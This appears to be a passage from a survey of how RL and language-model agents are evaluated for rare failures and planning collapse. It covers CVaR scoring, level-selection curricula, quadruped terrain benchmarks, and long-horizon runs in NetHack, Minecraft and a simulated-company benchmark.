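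$$\text{CVaR}_{25\%} = \frac{\frac{1}{16}\times 0 + \frac{3}{16}\times\frac{1}{4}}{\frac{4}{16}} = 0.1875.$$

Their simulation with 2,000 levels gives 0.19.

Their correction is called cross-fitting. The tester runs two separate passes of four episodes, ranks the levels on the first pass and scores the worst quarter on the second. The tester then swaps the roles of the passes and averages the two results. Luck in one pass is independent of luck in the other, so the expected score is 0.5, and the simulation gives 0.49. The repeat runs by Rutherford and colleagues remove the same bias.

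Both corrections can err in the other direction, because a few episodes per level do not rank levels perfectly. Suppose an agent solves 80% of attempts on 5% of levels and 98% on the rest, so its true CVaR over the worst 5% is 80%. If a tester ran ten episodes per level and selected the 5% of levels with the lowest scores, more than a third of them would be levels where the agent's success rate is 98% but it had a bad run. Scoring the selected levels on the same episodes would give a CVaR of about 76%, and scoring them on new episodes would give about 87%. If the agent solved only 10% of attempts on the weak levels, ten episodes per level would identify nearly all of them.

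### Similar averages and different tails

Rutherford and colleagues used the protocol to compare curricula. The simplest is domain randomisation, which trains the agent on random levels. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores the random levels that get a high score and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels to create new ones. Their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), selects levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

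The methods were tested on JaxNav, which simulates a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot knows the direction of the goal, but its laser scanner reaches only 6 metres on a map 11 metres wide and cannot detect anything behind a wall. All the methods had similar average success rates on the full set of 10,000 levels. SFL did better than the others on the worst levels, for a wide range of choices about what share of the levels to count as worst.

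In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL clearly beat the others when each agent was scored on its worst generated mazes. A developer who tested only on the hand-designed mazes would have concluded that the choice of curriculum hardly mattered. On easier generated mazes, with at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods scored about the same.

Each agent has its own worst levels, so two agents with the same CVaR may fail on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared two methods' success rates on each level. All the methods solved most levels, and SFL had the higher success rate on more of the remaining levels than the method it was compared with.

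These results are good evidence that averages hide differences in robustness, but weaker evidence about the effect of hidden information, because neither task had a fully observed version for comparison. In JaxNav, the levels that agents solved only sometimes tended to involve tight turns around obstacles rather than long routes, so some of the failures probably came from poor steering.

### Regret and learnability

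PLR and ACCEL aim to choose levels with high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return:

$$\text{Regret}_\ell(\pi) = J(\pi^*_\ell, \ell) - J(\pi, \ell).$$

The policy $\pi^*_\ell$ only has to be good on level $\ell$, so it can head straight for the goal as if it knew the layout. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, with no discounting, the regret on a solvable level is $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. On an impossible level, the regret is 0 because even the best policy fails.

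SFL instead uses learnability, $p(1-p)$. Rutherford and colleagues explain $p$ as the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and $1-p$ as how much it could still improve.

| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is useful for rare failures because it does not depend on how common a level is. In the two-door task, an agent that always opens the left door has a regret of 110 when the prize is on the right, while an agent that inspects has a regret of 1 on every level. An agent that minimises its largest regret will therefore inspect, however rare the right-hand levels are. Learnability would not reveal the failure, because the agent that always opens the left door succeeds on every common level and fails on every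 rare one, so every level has a learnability score of 0.

Regret is hard to calculate because developers rarely know the best possible return. PLR and ACCEL estimate regret using the critic's predictions of future reward. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded the critic's predictions. MaxMC compares the critic's prediction with the highest return the agent has achieved on that level.

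Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates on 2,500 JaxNav levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability but was very noisy. They suspect that the critic predicts badly because so much of the map is hidden. As a result, the older methods spent most of their training on levels the agent had already mastered:

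| Curriculum | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| SFL | 59% | 0.22 |

An agent trained using true regret, which scores levels by $1-p$ with impossible levels removed, matched SFL on JaxNav. Without that filter, the method did poorly because it kept choosing impossible levels.

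On JaxNav, SFL works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the agent on each for 2,000 steps.
2. Keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train the agent on levels drawn from those 100 for 50 updates.
4. Repeat with new random levels.

The extra runs added little time because the simulator handles thousands of levels in parallel. Training took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation.

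This procedure can greatly increase practice on a rare level. If a kind of level comes up once in 10,000 draws and an example reaches the top 100, it gets about 1% of the training until the next selection, a hundred times its natural share. But only 39% of the batches of 5,000 would contain such a level, and the agent would already have to solve it sometimes for it to be selected. An agent that never solves the rarest cases, like one in the Zipfian experiments, would get no direct help with them. SFL may still improve performance in the tail indirectly if levels of medium difficulty teach skills required for harder ones.

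Much of SFL's advantage seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. Choosing uniformly among the remaining levels still beat the older methods, though by a smaller margin than SFL did.

### Learning which levels to choose

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace the fixed selection rule with learned probabilities. Their method, NCC, stores 4,000 levels and gives each one a probability $y_i$ of appearing in training. While the agent learns to do better on the levels it gets, the probabilities change to increase

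$$\sum_i y_i s_i + \tau H(y),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of level $i$, such as its regret, and $H(y)$ is the entropy, which is largest when all levels are equally likely. The setting $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads its choices. For a fixed agent, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.05$, a level with a regret of 0.5 would come up 7.4 times as often as one with a regret of 0.4.

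The entropy term also makes a convergence proof possible. Earlier theory described what an agent would achieve if its contest with the level chooser reached an equilibrium, but did not show that it would reach one. Monette and colleagues prove that at some point in training their method finds a policy that small changes can barely improve, though it may not be the best policy overall. The proof assumes a fixed set of levels, simple gradient steps and a score such as regret. Most of their experiments used PPO, and they often replaced low-scoring levels or used learnability as the score. These choices depart from the proof's assumptions, so the case for the practical method depends on its experimental results.

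On Minigrid, where regret can be calculated, NCC with regret did far better on the worst levels than any other method, including SFL. This fits the earlier finding that true regret is a better guide than estimates of it, which are not a good guide. On XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid tasks with varying rules, regret had to be estimated, and NCC improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability.

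Their third test was the survival game Craftax. Because its episodes do not simply succeed or fail, they replaced $p(1-p)$ with the standard deviation of the agent's returns on a level, and gave less weight to levels whose mean return was far from the overall average. NCC and SFL performed about equally well with this score. On both Craftax and XLand-Minigrid, the methods compared roughly the same way on the worst levels as on average, so averages do not always hide differences between methods there.

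### Regret that the agent cannot avoid

The best policy for a single level can act as if it knew information that is hidden from the agent. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that this advantage can stall a regret-based curriculum.

Their example has two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. They look identical to the agent, which gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. If it turns left with probability $q$, its expected return is $2q-1$ in the first maze and $1-2q$ in the second. The best possible return is 1 in either, so the two regrets are

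$$2(1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad 2q.$$

The larger of these is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where both are 1. No amount of training can reduce it further.

If we add ordinary mazes that the agent could learn to solve, each with a reward of 0.9, its regret on them can never exceed 0.9. A curriculum that always picks the levels with the highest regret will therefore train the agent only on T-mazes. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, even though its largest regret is as low as any policy could make it. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

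Learnability has a similar weakness. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so these mazes get the highest possible learnability, 0.25, the same as a level that requires a skill the agent has half learned. SFL's Minigrid version keeps half of its training levels random, which would limit the effect.

Beukman and colleagues propose to settle the unavoidable cases first and then move on:

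1. Find the policy with the smallest possible largest regret, and the levels that a regret-maximising curriculum would choose for it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every history that can occur on those levels.
3. Minimise the largest regret on the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in other histories.
4. Repeat until the curriculum has covered every level.

They prove that each round preserves the overall guarantee and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the example, the agent keeps guessing in the T-mazes and learns to solve the others. It can do both because it can tell an ordinary maze from a T-maze. If some ordinary mazes produced the same observations as T-mazes, the second step would keep its behaviour fixed there too, even if a different choice would have been better for those mazes.

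Covering every level is infeasible in large tasks, and "Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" describes its algorithm, ReMiDi, as a proof of concept. In the paper's experiments, agents stopped improving under an ordinary regret curriculum but kept learning under ReMiDi.

Unavoidable guesses also make tail scores harder to interpret. Both T-mazes have a path to the goal, so they would pass the solvability check in Rutherford and colleagues' protocol. An agent that guessed sensibly would still score only 50% on them, and such mazes could easily make up its worst 1% of levels. To tell whether such a score reflects bad planning, a tester would need to know the best score possible for an agent with the same view.

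### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Most of this evidence comes from mazes and grid worlds, but Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots (W01-TEK, Go1, Go2, Barkour and Spot). The actor, the network that chooses the robot's movements, cannot see the terrain and relies on readings from the robot's own body. During training, the critic also receives a small map of terrain heights.

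A level is a terrain described by eight numbers, such as slope, step height and gap width. To make it easier, the researchers shrink its features towards flat ground, so that difficulty 0.25 has slopes and steps a quarter of their full size. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point. The curricula fall into five groups:

- Domain randomisation (DR) uses full-difficulty levels. DR-easy uses levels at difficulty 0.1, and DR-mixed varies the difficulty at random.
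- Terrain-CL gives each group of 32 simulated robots one terrain. It makes the terrain harder when at least half of them succeed and easier when they cover less than half the distance they should.
- PLR and a version of SFL replay full-difficulty levels. This version keeps PLR's store of levels and changes only the score.
- ACCEL and three variants start with easy levels and gradually alter them.
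- PAIRED and three variants train a second agent and use its return, minus the first agent's, as an estimate of regret.

The researchers trained the same kind of PPO agent with every curriculum, using five training runs per robot. They then tested each agent on 2,048 random levels at difficulty 0.25 and on a held-out set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. Each cell in the table gives the percentage success rate on the random levels, then on the held-out terrain. ACCEL-LP is the variant that favours levels on which the agent's return has recently risen.

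| Curriculum | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 |
| DR-easy | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 |
| Terrain-CL | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 |
| SFL version | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 |
| ACCEL-LP | 64.0 / 40.4 | 28.0 / 23.0 | 59.0 / 30.1 |

On Go1, DR-easy and Terrain-CL differ by less than a point on random levels but by 7.2 points on held-out terrain. The 7.2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations between training runs on the held-out terrain are below 1 point.

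A developer who used the random levels as a validation set would have chosen ACCEL-LP for Go1 and Terrain-CL for Go2. On held-out terrain, those agents score more than 5 points below the best available ones. On Barkour, the SFL agent scores highest on held-out terrain despite solving barely half as many random levels as Terrain-CL, though its held-out lead over Terrain-CL is within the noise. On W01-TEK and Spot, the same curriculum leads on both sets.

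The held-out terrain is also harder, which complicates the comparison. Random levels at difficulty 0.25 have slopes of at most 5 degrees and steps of at most 2 centimetres, before scaling for the robot's size. The held-out set starts at those limits and goes up to four times as much. DR-easy trains on steps below 1 centimetre, so it unsurprisingly falls behind. It already trails Terrain-CL by 3.8 points on Go1 on random levels at difficulty 0.5. But difficulty does not explain everything, since ACCEL-LP narrowly leads on Go1 at that difficulty too.

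A score on the worst random levels would not have revealed the problem. On Go1, DR-easy scores 60.4% over the worst quarter of levels, with cross-fitting, and Terrain-CL scores 60.9%. On four of the five robots, every curriculum among the best on the worst quarter was also among the best by average score. The random levels contained nothing as steep as most of the held-out terrain.

CVaR shows no tail on W01-TEK, where agents trained with DR succeed in 84.5% of episodes overall and 84.6% on the supposed worst quarter. They succeed in 87.3% of episodes on flat ground, so terrain causes few of their failures at this difficulty. Chance also affects results on other robots, because commands are drawn at random for each episode. On Go1, even a robot that followed its commands perfectly would cover the required distance only about 70% of the time, because some commands make it turn too much.

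The worst quarter of levels is also broad enough to hide a rare failure. If an agent with an average of 84.5% succeeded in only 10% of attempts on one level in 200, its CVaR over the worst quarter would fall only to about 83.4%, a smaller change than the difference between training runs. To find such a weakness, a benchmark would need to score a smaller share of the worst levels and run more than four episodes on each level.

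Two results differ from what the maze experiments would suggest. First, DR was never among the best curricula on any robot, even on the full-difficulty levels it trained on, while DR-easy and DR-mixed, which don't use a score to choose levels, often did well. Second, PAIRED did poorly on four of the robots. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had described one way PAIRED can fail. In a car-racing game, the main agent fell so far behind its partner that it could not drive simple round tracks after 5 million steps. The paper proposed having the main agent imitate its partner, but on the walking robots this changed PAIRED's success on random levels by at most 1.3 points. Having the two agents imitate each other gave the best results on Spot and almost no success on Go2.

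Gilewicz and colleagues did not train agents that could see the terrain, so their results do not show how many failures happen because agents cannot see it. Their comparisons also use five training runs each and do not correct for the large number of tests, so small differences in rank are uncertain.

### Training directly for the worst episodes

A curriculum changes which levels an agent trains on, but a developer can also change the objective and train the agent to maximise CVaR. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes the standard method, which is to run a batch of episodes and update the policy using only the worst share $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a batch of 400, the agent learns from only 20 episodes, so it needs roughly 20 times as much data as an ordinary agent.

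The discarded episodes include the agent's successes, which creates a second problem that Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". Let $\hat q_\alpha$ be the return that separates the worst share from the rest. The standard method multiplies each episode's effect on the policy by

$$R_i - \hat q_\alpha \quad\text{if } R_i \le \hat q_\alpha, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Agent B, for example, fails in 6.4% of episodes, so in a large batch its worst 5% all have a return of 0, and $\hat q_\alpha = 0$. The failures then have no effect because $R_i - \hat q_\alpha = 0$. Since the method also drops the successes, the agent stops learning.

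Greenberg and colleagues prove that escaping from such a plateau is very unlikely when many more than a share $\alpha$ of episodes have the same lowest return. If the share is $\beta$ and each batch has $N$ episodes, the chance of escaping within $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 25\%$ and $N = 400$, it is below one in ten million even after a million steps.

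Their Guarded Maze shows the problem in practice. Reaching the target earns 16 points and each step costs 1, up to a total of 32. The short route passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a toll averaging 32 points. The agent sees its own location but not whether a guard is there. The toll costs 6.4 points on average, and the short route still has the higher mean return. But tolls follow an exponential distribution, so in the worst 5% of episodes on that route the agent pays about

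$$32\,(1 + \ln 4) \approx 76 \text{ points}.$$

The long route therefore has a much better CVaR, but the standard method never learned it. Early in training, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and all had the same low return, so the few successful trips along the long route never influenced the policy.

The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. Training begins with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the agent has time to learn from its successes. A sampler also learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces them more often. Each episode is weighted to correct for this oversampling, much as in the guided search for rare failures. If the sampler could draw directly from the worst share of episodes, the method would make up for the twentyfold loss of data.

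CeSoR achieved both a higher CVaR and a higher mean return than the standard CVaR method in the Guarded Maze, in a driving task and in a server-allocation task. In the maze, it learned to take the long route, while an agent trained to maximise mean return took the short one because that route had the higher mean.

CeSoR requires the developer to be able to control the conditions that matter, such as how often the guard appears. The agent doesn't need to observe these conditions, so the method can work when information is hidden. But if a dangerous condition isn't adjustable, the sampler cannot make it occur more often than it would by chance.

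## Evidence from long games and language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far were small networks trained for one kind of task. For larger systems, the evidence depends on where the agent learned. Some policies learn by reinforcement learning in the same environment where researchers test them, so their training and test scores can be compared. A general language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually learns outside the game or simulated company where researchers test it, and its developers chose it for its performance on other tasks. Its failures can show planning collapse, but they cannot show a validation-to-test gap without a validation score on the same task.

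### Craftax

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed Craftax to be fast to simulate and hard to master. They considered NetHack and Minecraft too slow for research without enormous computing power, and Minigrid and Procgen too easy. The full game is much harder than Craftax-Classic, a simpler version in which a PPO agent averages 90% of the optimal reward after a billion steps, which take less than an hour on one GPU.

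The agent sees only the part of the map around its character, so it has to explore each floor to find the way down and cannot see what is on the floors below. It also has to prepare for dangers long before it meets them. In Cornelisse's example, gathering materials for armour on the surface exposes the agent to monsters, but the armour makes it easier to survive in the dungeon later. An episode can last 100,000 steps, so it is hard for a learning algorithm to work out which early decisions led to a late reward.

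Late achievements are rare because the agent has to survive everything that comes before them. In Cornelisse's 1,000 episodes with an untrained network, the agent placed a stone about 1% of the time and entered the dungeon 0.4% of the time. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. The final boss is on level 8, eight levels below the surface. If an agent got from each level to the next half the time, it would reach the boss in

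$$0.5^8 \approx 0.4\%$$

of episodes. At 80% per level it would get there in 17% of episodes, and at 90% in 43%. Small improvements on the early levels therefore give the agent far more practice on the late ones.

How often each case comes up in Craftax depends in large part on the agent's own skill, whereas in the Zipfian tasks the environment sets it. Generating more Craftax worlds isn't enough to fix the problem, because a weak agent will die early in those too.

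In September 2026, Cornelisse described her PPO agent, which has an LSTM and 14 million parameters and was trained from scratch for 20 billion steps, or at least 200,000 episodes. It earns a return of 162, which is 71% of the maximum. It makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to level 6.

The result is good evidence that standard algorithms with ordinary memory can handle long tasks under partial observability. It is much weaker evidence about their reliability, because a single figure does not show how much the return varies between worlds.

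### The Oracle Performance Gap

Language models can also be trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's own training questions, so training and test can again be compared. Chen and colleagues' *Rethinking RL Evaluation* proposes a measure for this called the Oracle Performance Gap. One copy of a model trains on the training questions, and a second copy, the "oracle", trains on the test questions. Both then answer the test questions, and the gap is the difference between their scores.

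The Oracle Performance Gap compares two policies on the same set of tasks, unlike the train-to-test gap, which compares one policy on two sets. An Oracle Performance Gap close to zero means that training on the test questions themselves gives hardly any advantage, but this shows only that a policy learns nearly the same things from either set of questions.

The two-door task shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the training and test sets both happen to contain only levels with the prize on the left. An agent trained on either set learns to open the left door, and both agents score 10 on the test, so the gap is zero. If the prize is then on the right in half of the levels, both agents average

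$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45,$$

while an agent that inspects first still gets 9. Nothing in the original scores would have predicted this, because the test set had the same blind spot as the training set. This is the combination that Chen and colleagues found in language models.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s, and for years it was a standard example of a game that AI agents could not finish. The player has to discover the layout of each floor, including hidden doors, and death is permanent. To win, or "ascend" as players call it, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and offer it to the character's god.

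GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026), a blog post with a public server record of the game. Kenny believes it was the first win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had tried to build a perfect interface for earlier models by hand, but they struggled. Astra wrote its own harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The harness let it send several actions at once, hand tedious jobs to helper programs and keep notes in files, so it did not have to fit the whole game into one conversation.

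The win shows that a language model can beat NetHack, but one win in three attempts gives only a very rough idea of how often Astra would succeed. Even if the attempts were independent, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. Kenny also describes the run as "open book, including the source", so Astra could look up rules that most players have to learn by losing games.

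There are other reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to every game of NetHack. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the earlier wins by bots and AI systems, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds (the numbers that fix a game's random events) and beginner-friendly characters. One bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes NetHack hard. One game cannot show how lucky Astra's seed was. The effect of playing a Valkyrie is easier to check, by running a test with randomly assigned characters and seeds.

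Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, which sells software-testing tools, report in November 2026 that their own system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. The median time on those seeds is under two minutes. That median excludes the failures, so it shows only that at least about 40% of all seeds take under two minutes.

Their figure also measures something different from what Kenny asked about. The system searches for a winning path through a given game and can abandon one continuation to try another, whereas a player gets one try and has to choose without knowing what is hidden. The search is still useful for evaluation because it shows that most seeds can be won. If an agent loses on one of those seeds, the loss can't be blamed on an impossible game. Rutherford and colleagues make the same check before they score an agent's worst mazes.

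### Two runs in Minecraft

In Minecraft a player who dies comes back, so an agent can make many mistakes and still win. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs, and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. Nobody assigned them roles or gave them a plan. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes on the Easy setting, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

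That is about one death every eleven minutes for each player. The run is therefore impressive evidence that the team could recover from deaths, but not that its error rate was low. The players shared what they learned and retrieved the items they dropped when they died. In NetHack, the first of those deaths would have ended the game. The agents took 13 and a half hours, half the run, to reach the dragon's dimension, and the last two of the thirteen steps to victory took the other half.

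*'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, from Tom's Hardware, describes GPT-6 Astra's solo run in a 141-hour test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Astra got further than any earlier AI system in that test. During the run, a creeper, an exploding monster, destroyed the chest holding Astra's most valuable items and the bed that marked where its character would reappear after death. After discovering the loss, Astra spent several hours doing almost nothing except farming potatoes.

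This looks like planning collapse after a rare setback, which a shorter test might never have included. But the recording does not show the cause. Farming could be a sensible way to rebuild, though Vals AI did not think so, or the agent may have kept returning to the same small task because of its notes. The run is hard to compare with the Gemini team's because the two used different models, controls and numbers of players. A fairer experiment would save the game just before the explosion and run it many times from there, with and without the loss.

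### Planning on guesses

An agent that cannot see the whole task has to decide how far to plan on facts it has not checked. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared two extremes:

- A conservative agent plans only with what it has observed. It might go as far as the next unexplored room, look around and plan again.
- An aggressive agent fills in the missing facts with guesses, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects one of its actions.

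They tried each strategy in two forms. In the planner form, the language model writes the actions itself. In the formalizer form, it describes the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a classical planning program works out the actions.

The main test was Coin Collector, with 100 nine-room floor plans. The agent knows which room the coin is in, but not how the rooms connect. In one condition, the aggressive agents also received statistics such as "83% of the time, room_3 is to the west of room_8". The second test used 100 household tasks based on ALFWorld, where the agent has to find an object in a five-room home and move it somewhere else. The agent received no statistics in this test, but common sense helps because the homes have realistic contents. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but the main household comparison left out Gemini because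 of its cost.

The aggressive and conservative strategies solved a similar share of the problems. In Coin Collector without statistics, the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts than the conservative agents and saved only a few calls to the language model. With statistics, they needed around 40% fewer calls but still had more failed attempts. The household tasks gave a similar result for planners, but for formalizers the conservative version failed more.

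The similar success rates depend on how cheap mistakes are in these environments. When an agent tries to walk through a door that isn't there, it stays where it is, gets an error message and can plan again. Suppose a conservative planner solves a task in ten calls without a failed attempt, and an aggressive one solves it in six calls, of which five end in a rejected action. If a call costs $c$ and a failure costs $f$, the aggressive planner is cheaper only when

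$$5f < 4c.$$

A failure therefore has to be less bad than making 0.8 calls. That may be true of a wrong click on a website, but not of a ruined laboratory sample. Huang and colleagues make a similar recommendation, though they have not tested it outside their two artificial domains.

They also conclude that aggressive formalizers treat the statistics nearly as facts. In part, the format forces them to. Ordinary PDDL has no convenient way to express an 83% chance, so a model has to either write the connection down as true or leave it out. The models did include high-probability connections much more often than low-probability ones, which suggests that they took some account of the numbers. But the plan that comes out is still certain about things that are not. If it relies on three independent connections with a probability of 83% each, it is right the first time in only

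$$0.83^3 \approx 57\%$$

of cases.

The experiment does not test what happens when the statistics are wrong, which is the case that matters for rare levels. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same 100 floor plans they used for testing, so the statistics were exact. They acknowledge that they infer the danger of wrong statistics from how much the models rely on statistics. A floor plan that breaks the usual pattern is the closest thing to a rare level here, but the main results average over all floor plans.

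The conservative formalizer lost accuracy even when it was given the whole floor plan, because it did not update the agent's location in its PDDL file. These failures did not involve guessing, but without the fully observed control, a researcher could easily have attributed them to missing information.

A planner that started aggressively and turned conservative after a set number of failures had fewer failed attempts than the purely aggressive planner and made nearly as few calls. But DeepSeek-Flash, used as a formalizer with the same rule, failed more often than it did with a purely aggressive or purely conservative strategy, mostly because it lost track of which room the agent was in.

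### Making the same task longer

Long tasks differ from short ones in many ways besides length, so comparing an agent's scores on the two does not isolate the effect of length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to vary length systematically. They define a task's intrinsic horizon, $H^*$, as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has a horizon of 8, even if an agent takes 50 actions.

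Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts further necessary steps, such as permission checks in an operating system or extra filters in a database query. Breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one, so that the horizon becomes

$$H^*_{\text{breadth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H_i^* + \varepsilon(s),$$

where $s$ is the number of tasks and $\varepsilon(s)$ the extra actions needed to switch between them and check the results.

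Joining tasks gives a useful baseline for planning collapse. If an agent completes each of three tasks 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should complete all three in

$$0.95^3 \approx 86\%$$

of attempts. A score near 86% would mean that ordinary errors had simply added up. If the score were 40%, something about the combination would be making the agent worse, such as forgetting an instruction from the start of the first task.

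Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 recordings of agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Performance fell as tasks required more steps, but the number of steps at which agents broke down varied widely between types of task. A robot agent could be reliable on one-step tasks and fail completely on tasks that took three steps in a row, while web agents coped with similar numbers of steps.

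To find out why the agents failed, the researchers sorted the failures into seven types:

| Type | Example or meaning |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent does not notice that a command failed |
| Instruction | The agent misreads an ambiguous request |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a certain column |
| Planning error | The agent stacks blocks before clearing the space |
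| Memory limitation | The agent's memory cannot keep the information it needs |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent loses a constraint that it was given earlier |
| History error accumulation | Early mistakes compound over later steps |

Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and that agents need better methods for planning and remembering.

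The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive, but it depends on labels assigned by a language model, which was first checked against human experts on 40 recordings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 between the model and the human labels, but only 0.61 between the human annotators. The model can therefore reproduce the final labels well, but people do not always agree about what went wrong. One recording can also have several labels, and a longer recording offers more opportunities to find a planning or memory error, which could account for some of the change in the mix of failures.

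### A simulated company

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model manages a simulated startup for a year, a long task in which early mistakes are expensive. The startup has eight employees, six clients and $200,000. The model chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and tries to finish each one before its deadline. If the money runs out, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

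The main hidden fact is which clients are reliable. About a third of them offer attractive pay, then at least triple the work once the agent has accepted a contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can discover this by comparing the work before and after it accepts. But its conversation history covers only the last 20 turns, so it has to write the client's name in a permanent notepad or risk making the same mistake again. Its task is much like that of the two-door agent, which has to remember its inspection on the way down the corridor.

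He and colleagues tested twelve models in April 2026, with three seeds each. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies | Notepad entries per 100 turns | Average contracts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
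| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Across all twelve models, 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. He and colleagues point out that some of these models score similarly on standard benchmarks, so someone choosing a model by those scores would have had little warning of bankruptcy. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and do not establish the limit of what language models can do now.

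The averages hide large differences between runs of the same model. Opus 4.6 finished one seed with $750,000, so its other two runs averaged about $1.53 million. Sonnet averaged $103,000, but two of its three runs went bankrupt, so the third must have finished with about $310,000, well above the starting capital.

Three seeds are enough to show that outcomes vary widely, but far too few to measure the risk of bankruptcy. A model with no bankruptcies in three runs could still have a true bankruptcy rate of up to 63%, using the same calculation as for a clean validation record. For a model with two bankruptcies in three runs, the 95% interval is 9% to 99%.

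Three seeds are also too few to separate the leading models. Opus leads GLM-5 by $60,000, but the usual 95% interval for Opus's mean would extend about $1.1 million in each direction even if its two better runs had been identical. The large differences between models are more believable, because He and colleagues found that the models' relative performance was consistent across seeds.

Because some of the information is visible, YC-Bench can also help separate failures of inference from failures of planning. Hidden information can explain why an agent accepts work from a dishonest client for the first time. Poor staffing is a planning failure, because the agent can look up both the amount of work and each employee's speed. It accounted for a substantial share of missed deadlines in 7 of the 11 models in this breakdown. Repeatedly accepting contracts from a client that the agent has already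 identified as dishonest is also a planning failure, and even Opus did this once, in August of its worst year.

In the clearest example of an abandoned plan, Sonnet used turn 7 of one run to write down a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution, which is a fair description of its failure to use the formula. But the instructions given to every model also said "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", so Sonnet was following the prompt when it broke its one-contract rule. Testing it again without that sentence would show how much of the failure came from the prompt.

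He and colleagues report that notepad use was the strongest predictor of success, but it may reflect a model's capability as much as it causes good results. Sonnet wrote more notes than GLM-5 but earned far less. What the agent writes and whether it acts on its notes also matter.

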